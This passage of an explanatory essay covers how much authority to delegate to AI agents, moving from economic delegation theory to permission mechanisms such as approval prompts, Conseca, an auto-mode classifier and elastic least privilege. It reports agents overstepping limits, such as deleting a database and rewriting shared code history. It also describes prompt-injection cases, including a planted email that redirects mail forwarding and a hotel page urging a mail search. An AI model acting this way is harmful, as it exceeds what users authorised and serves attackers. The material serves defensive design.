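For b = 0.3, the cap is 0.7, which is €600, and the loss is 0.054. The table also shows each loss as a typical error in euros (its square root, converted back from the scale):

| | Assistant overspends by €150 (b = 0.3) | Assistant overspends by €50 (b = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana fixes the price at €500 | 0.083 (€144) | 0.083 (€144) |
| No limit | 0.090 (€150) | 0.010 (€50) |
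| Best cap | 0.054 (€116), at €600 | 0.0087 (€47), at €700 |

A more complicated set of permitted prices wouldn't help. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) reports that Holmström proved the best set is an interval under these assumptions. A minimum price would be useless here because the assistant never wants to spend too little.

### What justifies a wider grant

Ball and Gao give a condition for the best cap, which also applies in many cases where some circumstances are more likely than others. The cap should equal the average of the actions the principal would want in the circumstances where it binds. In Ana's case, a €600 cap binds whenever the right price is above €450. The right price in those cases averages €600, so she has no reason to raise or lower the cap.

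The cap should be higher the more closely the assistant's interests align with Ana's. At a bias of €50 the cap is €700, and at €150 it is €600. At €250 it is €500, and the assistant spends all of it whatever it has found out, so Ana might as well decide herself.

How much the assistant can find out also matters. If the right price could only be between €400 and €600, the assistant would have little to discover and its bias of €150 would be more than half the range, so Ana should fix the price at €500. If the right price could be anywhere from €100 to €900, the best cap for the same assistant would be €750.

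A cap can also make delegation worthwhile when unlimited delegation isn't. Without a cap, Ana gains by delegating only if b² is below 1/12, which means a bias under €144, but with the best cap she gains at any bias under €250. If the assistant's bias lies between those two figures, delegating with the best cap is better for Ana than either trusting the assistant completely or doing the job herself.

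Even the best cap will sometimes block a booking that both Ana and the assistant want. In the example, the right price is above €600 in 30% of cases. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) explains that the principal should accept this because the delegate would choose higher actions too often if she allowed them. So having to turn down a €610 room that Ana would have approved doesn't by itself show that €600 was the wrong limit.

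Later work examined when an interval remains best. Melumad and Shibano (1991) let the delegate's bias vary with the circumstances. According to Ball and Gao, they found that an interval is still optimal unless the bias is very sensitive to the circumstances, in which case the principal should offer just two actions. Alonso and Matouschek's *Optimal delegation* (2008) showed more generally that intervals are optimal when the delegate's preferences are sufficiently aligned with the principal's.

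### Control and the effort to learn

In the hotel example, the assistant learns the right price without effort. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) studies what happens when learning takes effort. It distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. A manager who must approve every project but has no time to study them will usually accept whatever her staff recommend, so the staff have the real authority. Ana would be in the same position if she approved every tool call without reading it.

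In their model, a principal and a delegate each try to find out which of several projects is best for them. Let E be the chance that the principal succeeds, V the delegate's benefit from its own favourite project, and βV its benefit from hers, where β is at most 1. The delegate's reward for raising its own chance of success is proportional to

(1 − E)V if the principal has the right to decide

(1 − βE)V if the delegate has it

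In the first case, an informed principal overrules the delegate, so the delegate's work is wasted. With E = 0.5 and β = 0.4, the delegate's reward is 0.5V under the principal's control and 0.8V under delegation. The principal also puts in less effort after delegating, which lowers E and encourages the delegate further. The drawback for her is that an informed delegate picks its own favourite.

Aghion and Tirole conclude that a principal should keep decisions she already knows a lot about, because the delegate's initiative adds little there. They also describe an intermediate arrangement in which the delegate acts without prior approval and the principal can reverse the decision at some loss, so she intervenes only when the stakes justify it. This arrangement does not help with irreversible acts.

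The argument doesn't apply to every kind of control. According to the paper, closer monitoring improves behaviour when both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement. Forbidding the assistant to delete Ana's mail therefore needn't make it less willing to compare hotels, though it might become less willing if Ana chose the hotel again from scratch.

Some limits can encourage the delegate to learn more. In Ball and Gao's model, the best set of permitted actions often excludes those close to what the delegate would choose if it had learned nothing. Ana might rule out the chain hotel that the assistant would otherwise book without looking at any others. This can backfire, since the chain hotel may turn out to be the best choice for both of them. In the different setting of *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022), restricting the delegate's options never benefits the principal,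 because the loss from excluding what turns out to be the right option outweighs the benefit of the extra learning.

All these models assume that the delegate weighs the effort of learning against some private benefit. That describes an employee better than a program, because how much a program searches depends largely on its training and settings. A narrow grant can still prevent a program from learning, but it does so more directly, by denying access to the information.

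### An experiment on giving up control

In *The Lure of Authority* (2013), Fehr, Herz and Wilkening turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a game to test whether people delegate when it is to their advantage. The 504 players, including those in follow-up experiments, were mainly students in Zurich.

Each pair saw 36 cards. One lay face up and paid each player 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one was the principal's favourite and paid her 40 points, another was the delegate's favourite and paid the delegate 40, and the rest paid nothing. The game then went as follows:

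1. The principal kept the right to choose a card or gave it irrevocably to the delegate.
2. Each player bought a chance of seeing all the cards, from 0% for nothing to 100% for 25 points.
3. The player without the right to choose recommended a card.
4. The other player chose one.

The main experiment lasted ten rounds, with new random pairings each round. Four versions differed in how much each player earned from the other's favourite card:

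| Principal's points from the delegate's favourite | Delegate's points from the principal's favourite | Predicted delegation | Actual delegation | Principal's average earnings if she kept control | If she delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0% | 13.9% | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| 20 | 35 | 0% | 16.3% | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| 35 | 35 | 100% | 35.5% | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| 35 | 20 | 100% | 42.7% | 18.4 | 26.6 |

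Principals delegated more often when their interests were closer to the delegate's, as predicted, but far less often than was profitable. Those who delegated earned 30% more than those who didn't in the third version and 45% more in the fourth. Because principals chose whether to delegate, the two groups may have differed in other ways. Fehr and colleagues also asked principals how hard they expected the delegate to work. Judged by those expectations, 68% of the decisions to keep control in the third version and 92% in the fourth cost the principal money.

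Practice only partly overcame principals' reluctance to delegate. In a 50-round version with a larger reward for delegating, they delegated in 56.5% of the last 25 rounds. Dislike of being overruled seems to explain some of the reluctance. When the rules made overruling impossible, principals delegated 67.1% of the time, compared with 41.3% in a similar game that allowed it, even though delegating paid better in the game that allowed overruling.

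Players without control also worked less than the model predicts. Depending on the version, delegates in that role chose zero effort between 28.5% and 50.3% of the time, even though a small effort cost almost nothing. This suggests that lacking control can discourage people more than Aghion and Tirole's calculation implies.

These results and Microsoft's finding that companies grant far more cloud permissions than anyone uses can both be true, because the same person could easily be too reluctant to give up decisions and too generous with access. The players had to give up a choice completely, while an administrator who grants a permission keeps her own and saves herself the work of narrowing the one she grants. The experiment also offered only full control or none, so it doesn't show how people set a cap.

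### When the model's assumptions fail

Ana is unlikely to know the assistant's bias exactly. Suppose it overspends by either €50 or €250, with equal probability. The average is still €150, but the best cap is no longer €600. Averaging L′(c) over the two cases gives

c = 1 − √(average of b²)

which works out at about €570. Squaring gives the larger bias more weight, so uncertainty about a delegate is a reason for a tighter limit even if its average bias stays the same. This matters for language-model agents, whose rates of overreach varied widely with the product, the wording of the request and even between repeated runs. If the bias can change after an update, a cap based on last month's behaviour may also be out of date.

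Ana may not know how likely the various prices are either. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) finds an optimal rule for a principal in that position, under which she draws the permitted set at random. Depending on the bias, every set she might draw contains either a default action with a gap beside it or a common range of low actions. The delegate can therefore keep limited discretion, but the exact cap of 1 − b no longer applies.

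The model also assumes that Ana sticks to her limits. If the assistant can get the cap raised just by claiming that a more expensive room is justified, it will make that claim whenever the right price is above €450. Her loss then returns to 0.090, which is worse than if she had never delegated. She also has to accept the prices the assistant chooses below the cap. If it proposes €500, she can work out that the right price is €350, but if she cuts every proposal by €150, it has a reason to exaggerate. A card limit enforces the cap, but not her commitment to accept prices below it. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, replace binding commitment with a long-lived principal who deals with a series of delegates. A threshold like Ana's cap is still optimal when biases are small.

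Most grants cover more than one kind of action. Reading mail and changing a calendar don't lie on a single scale, so no single cap applies to both. The general problem still makes sense, because D can be any set. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018), for example, discusses models in which the principal can only allow or forbid each option the delegate finds.

When several actions involve amounts, limiting them together can work better than capping each one. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* finds cases where the best rule for two decisions permits only combinations along a line. Suppose the assistant tends to overspend by the same amount on the hotel and the train, and Ana's loss is the sum of the squared errors on each. If she fixes the total at €800, any extra money for the hotel must come out of the train fare. The two biases cancel, and the assistant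 divides the €800 exactly as she would have.

The assumption that fails most seriously for language-model agents is that nobody else steers the delegate. An attacker who wants Ana's assistant to book the most expensive room wants that whatever the right price is. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) analyses a delegate whose preferences likewise don't depend on the circumstances, though it isn't about attacks. If the principal lets such a delegate choose within an interval, she gains nothing from its information. She does better with a veto, which lets her accept the delegate's proposal or take an outside option.

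Usually, though, Ana faces an ordinary assistant that an attacker might occasionally control. If p is the chance that an attacker makes it spend up to the cap, the best cap satisfies

(1 − p)[b² − (1 − c)²] + p(2c − 1) = 0

If p is one in ten, the cap for the assistant with a €150 bias falls from €600 to about €575, and the cap for the assistant with a €50 bias falls from €700 to about €623. The better-aligned assistant's cap falls more because it was higher to begin with, and an attacker can spend up to the cap however well the assistant would otherwise have behaved. Better alignment still justifies a wider grant, but the difference between the two caps shrinks from €100 to about €48.

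## Widening a grant while the task is under way

Even Ana's best limit will block some rooms she would have paid for, so she may want a way to raise it. Widening a grant during the task is called an *elevation*, and it has to be based on something other than the assistant's word.

It also can't exceed what the party granting it holds, so in a chain of delegates the request may have to go back up to Ana. Beyond that, the methods differ in who decides and on what evidence:

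| Method | Who decides | Evidence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | Ana | the request as the software displays it | she approves without reading |
| Policy written for the task | a language model, before work starts | the request and trusted context | the policy omits what only untrusted data could reveal |
| Learned preferences | a model | past decisions by Ana and similar people | errors where people disagree |
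| Automatic review | a model, at each action | Ana's messages and the proposed action | it mistakes a related request for consent |
| Time-limited elevation | a rule or an approver | the delegate's role and the resource's sensitivity | the harm happens before the time runs out |
| Emergency access | the delegate, with later review | its own view of the emergency | exceptions become routine |
| Elastic least privilege | a program that issues credentials | power, session history and remaining budget | wrong labels, or a budget that is too large or too small |

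### Settling a choice or enlarging the grant

Some questions that come up during a task can be answered without new authority. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent is allowed to send a report to the contact at a partner organisation. A trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice. The agent then retrieves a document containing an instruction to copy Bob as well.

Using the directory to settle a choice that the grant left open means picking from the acts the grant already covers. The document proposes adding an act to that set, but it has no authority to enlarge the grant, however relevant it is to the task. Progent, a rule-based checker for tool calls, makes the same distinction by requiring approval for any expansion of a policy.

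Whether a change widens a grant depends on how the grant describes what it covers. If the grant allows the report to be sent to "the partner's contact", that means whoever the directory lists, so someone who can edit the directory can redirect the report to Bob without widening the grant. A system that relies on such a directory has to protect it as carefully as the grant.

Limiting the form of an answer doesn't give its source any authority either. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no". The answer carries little information, but it decides whether confidential data leaves the organisation, so the software must check that the source is entitled to approve the release. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends keeping two records for such checks, one of who passed authority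 to whom and one of where each piece of content came from. In the example involving Bob, the record of authority contains no grant that covers him, and the record of content shows that the request to copy him came from a retrieved document.

Ana can also authorise some changes in advance. She might allow "up to €600, or up to €750 if the travel desk's calendar lists a trade fair in Lyon". The original grant then covers the higher price during a fair, so the assistant needs no elevation. But this only helps with events she has thought of.

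### Asking the person

For anything else, the obvious approach is to ask her. Claude Code originally asked users before running commands or changing files, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that they approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of whole plans.

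If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The same article describes a more informative experiment, in which Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

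The decline fits older research on security warnings. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), that research found that people pay less attention to a warning as it repeats. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than people with something to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was introducing a replacement for the prompts.

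Users who read an approval prompt carefully may still approve a harmful action if the prompt doesn't explain it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

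*From Delegation to Action Approval* notes that experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often than beginners, but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole instead of judging each step. That is sensible when mistakes develop slowly, but it would probably not have saved PocketOS's database, which an agent deleted in nine seconds.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115. It warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so software shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference. It also recommends letting users indicate whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. If Ana rejects a payment to Hotel C, the assistant needs to know whether to try paying Hotel C another way or to look for another hotel.

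Users could instead write standing rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compared such rules with a prompt for every action and with automatic review by a model. The 113 participants had no professional software background. Those who wrote rules chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

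The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of overreaching actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than with a prompt for every action and 14.5 points lower than with automatic review. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent was working. In this group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, and participants had approved 133 of them when asked. The study compared whole designs, so it doesn't show why participants approved more under their own rules than when they had to approve every action.

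### Letting a model decide

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, in which a language model writes a policy for each task. The model receives the user's request, descriptions of the tools and any context the developer has marked as trusted, such as the user's contacts. It doesn't receive the contents of emails or files, where an attacker could plant an instruction. An ordinary program then checks each action against the policy.

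In one example, Alice asks an agent to answer her urgent work emails. Conseca's policy lets it send mail only from her account, only to addresses at her company and only with "urgent" in the subject line. The policy forbids deleting anything. If the agent tries an action the policy doesn't allow, the program blocks it and returns the policy's reason, so the agent can look for another way.

The prototype used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, on 20 invented tasks:

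| Policy | Tasks completed, on average |
|---|---|
| none | 14.0 |
| everything except deletion | 12.2 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |
| no changes of any kind | 0.0 |

Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email that told the agent to forward messages about security problems. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort her mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in her urgent emails.

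That exception shows the main limitation. If the user asks for whatever her manager's email requests, a model that can't read the email has to guess which actions to allow. In AuthBench, a test of model-written policies for coding tasks, models wrote policies that were both too broad and too narrow. Conseca also checks actions one at a time, so a policy that permits sending one email may permit sending hundreds. It narrows the starting grant well, but the prototype gives the user no way to override a refusal, so something else has to handle widening the grant.

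Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tried to predict which personal data each user would let an assistant share. They asked 205 people for their choices in a range of imagined situations. A language model then predicted each person's remaining answers from some of their earlier ones, a few personal details and the choices of people with similar preferences.

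| | Requests covered | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| With the person's earlier decisions | 100% | 85.1% |
| The same, confident predictions only | 25.9% | 94.4% |
| Without any earlier decisions | 100% | 66.9% |

With full coverage, the model granted 15.2% of the requests people would have refused and refused 14.8% of those they would have allowed. Accuracy overstates how well the model did, because participants allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the data, so a program that granted everything would have been right 69% of the time. Wu and colleagues also used only answers of "always share" or "never share", which left out cases where people were less certain.

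People disagreed most about account credentials, passports, payment details and travel itineraries, and least about things like music and hobbies. A permission assistant would therefore help Ana most with the data she worries about least. The assistant also predicts whether she is willing to share something, not whether the task needs it.

In Anthropic's auto mode, a classifier, itself a language model, decides whether to allow each action as the agent proposes it. Its input includes the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve, or the results of tool calls, which might contain planted instructions. Reading a file or editing one inside the project doesn't require its approval. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

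In Anthropic's original tests, the full system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had authorised. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history, even though doing so required a wider grant.

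In the later experiment, Anthropic found that auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers, far more than the testers refused. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. The commands were clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier to recognise than well-meant overreach. Anthropic still advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves.

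### Elevation for a limited time

Companies often give administrators extra rights only while they need them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes how commercial products can grant these rights automatically, require someone's approval or refuse them, depending on the person's role or the sensitivity of the access. Any rights granted then expire automatically.

The time limit doesn't improve the approver's decision, and a delegate can still copy records within minutes, as the thief did with the Drift tokens. A shorter limit reduces that exposure a little, but an assistant that hasn't finished has to ask again, and the extra prompts make approvers less attentive.

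### Emergency access

Hospitals can't always wait for approval, so many let a doctor open the record of a patient she isn't treating if she gives a reason. The hospital can review that reason later. People call this "breaking the glass", after the glass cover on a fire alarm.

In *Optimistic Security* (1999), Dean Povey proposed a general system for letting people exceed their usual rights, on the assumption that most who do so have a good reason. The system records what they do, holds them accountable for it and reverses the changes if the reason was bad.

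In practice, users can come to rely on the exception mechanism for routine access. Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied a month of access logs from hospitals in Norway in 2006. More than two in five users had used the mechanism, and they had opened the records of more than half the patients in the log. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that this use was too common to be exceptional. The log was also too large, and the stated reasons too uninformative, to review properly. The normal access rights were evidently too narrow for the work, so Røstad and Edsberg suggested using the log to improve them.

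A language-model agent fits Povey's approach badly because it has no job or reputation to lose in a later review, but some of its actions are still reversible. If the hotel floods while Ana is asleep, her assistant could be allowed to reserve a €680 room with free cancellation, as long as it alerts her immediately. The same arrangement would be unsuitable for forwarding her mail, because nobody can reverse a disclosure. Hospitals accept that risk because a delay can kill a patient, but a hotel booking seldom justifies it.

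### Elastic least privilege

The methods above mostly judge one request at a time. In October 2026, Simon Parkinson, Zhipeng Wang and Mustafa Mustafa proposed a system, *elastic least privilege*, that also considers what the agent already holds and how often it has asked. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* builds on earlier schemes for people. In 2004, for example, an advisory group to the American government suggested exchanging tokens that represented risk for access to secret documents. Later schemes gave employees a budget for access, but their designers worried that people would use up what was left before it expired.

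The proposal sets three boundaries on an agent's authority:

- The *baseline* is what the agent holds all the time, at no cost.
- The *envelope* is the most it can obtain without a change of policy by its owner.
- The *ceiling* forbids certain acts and combinations entirely, whatever the agent can afford.

Everything between the baseline and the envelope is available on a *lease*, which expires. While the agent holds a lease, it pays for it by the minute from a *budget* that refills over time. The program that issues credentials keeps the accounts and withdraws all leases if the budget reaches zero. The cost per minute is

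s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₙwₙ)

with one term for each lease. The weight w reflects the power of the operation. In the paper's example, reading costs 1, writing 3 and administering 9, where administering means changing settings or other people's rights. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent has made other requests recently.

The multiplier s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. It equals 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the combination that the session already has. For the combination of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something outside, the values are:

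| Properties the session has had | φ | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| one | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| two | 2/3 | 3 |
| all three | 1 | none, because the program refuses the request |

Suppose that, during the trade fair, Ana's assistant needs the company's exhibitor account to book a room. It already has the dates. Its baseline lets it read hotel websites, so the session has untrusted input from the start. The envelope includes reading the exhibitors' room list, which contains no private data, and booking from it. With the paper's example settings, the elevation might go like this:

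1. At 14:00, the assistant asks to read the room list. The weight is 1 and the multiplier 1.5, so this costs 1.5 units a minute. The lease can last up to 60 minutes.
2. At 14:04, it has found a room for €580 and asks for the right to book. Booking counts as writing, so the weight is 3 and the lease can last up to 20 minutes. It also changes something outside, which raises the multiplier to 3 for both leases.
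3. Because of the request four minutes earlier, h for the new lease is 1 + 0.25 × 2^(−4/30), or about 1.23. The total cost is now 3 × (1 + 1.23 × 3), or about 14 units a minute.
4. The program checks that the budget could cover ten minutes at this rate. That takes about 140 units, and the budget is full at 600, so it grants the lease.
5. At 14:06, the assistant has booked the room and gives up both leases. It has spent 4 × 1.5 + 2 × 14, or about 34 units.

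If the assistant had asked for both rights at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have used 240 units. The software gives these totals to the planner, the part of the assistant that chooses its actions, so the planner can compare the options before the assistant asks for rights.

Suppose a hotel's website contains an instruction to search Ana's mail. Her mail is sensitive data, so access to it would complete the forbidden combination. The session keeps a record of every property it has had, so the program refuses the request even though the budget is nearly full and the assistant no longer has the right to book.

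The weights don't replace Ana's other limits. A booking for €580 and one for €5,000 are both writes and use the same number of units, so she still needs the €600 condition. Reading her mail has the same weight as reading the room list, and only the "sensitive" label distinguishes them. If someone mislabels the mailbox, the ceiling won't protect it.

The budget does limit the total, across all leases, of each lease's weight multiplied by the minutes the agent holds it. Over an hour, that total can't exceed 600 + 5 × 60 = 900, because the budget starts with at most 600 units and gains 5 a minute. An owner can add more by approving a request that exceeds the remaining budget. The system combines such requests into one decision, so the owner sees fewer prompts but may still approve without reading.

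If an agent keeps leasing the same right, the system suggests that the owner add it to the baseline, much as Røstad and Edsberg proposed for hospitals. An attacker could misuse the design by exhausting the budget to block legitimate work or by using the displayed costs to find sensitive resources.

### What would test the proposal

Nobody has tested elastic least privilege. The published example comes from a short simulation, with settings chosen to make the system's behaviour visible. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* lists the work that remains:

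- **Planning:** compare agents that see no costs, agents with an instruction to prefer narrow tools, agents that see the costs, and agents that see them and have an enforced budget. Measure how often they choose broad tools, how much authority they hold and for how long, and whether they finish the task.
- **Settings:** replay recorded tasks and attacks to find weights and budgets that rarely interrupt honest work but quickly exhaust an attacker's budget.
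- **Labels:** check whether a program can correctly identify tools that handle untrusted input, sensitive data or outside communication.
- **Enforcement:** build the program that issues credentials, measure how long it takes to withdraw a lease, and verify that no sequence of requests can break the ceiling.
- **Owners:** compare combined requests with individual prompts, and record how often people approve malicious ones.
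- **Attacks:** try to drain the budget, disguise requests as routine or split a dangerous request into small ones.
- **Delegation:** test whether several agents can share a budget without together obtaining more than any one of them could alone.

The planning test matters most, because an agent has no reason of its own to save its budget. It might ignore how much of the budget each lease uses, or save budget by leaving the task unfinished. The earlier experiment in which models saw each tool's privilege level is somewhat encouraging, but those labels were fixed, whereas these amounts change with every lease the agent takes. If an agent ignores them, the ceiling and the budget will still limit what it can hold, but it will probably reach those limits more often and have to ask its owner for more.
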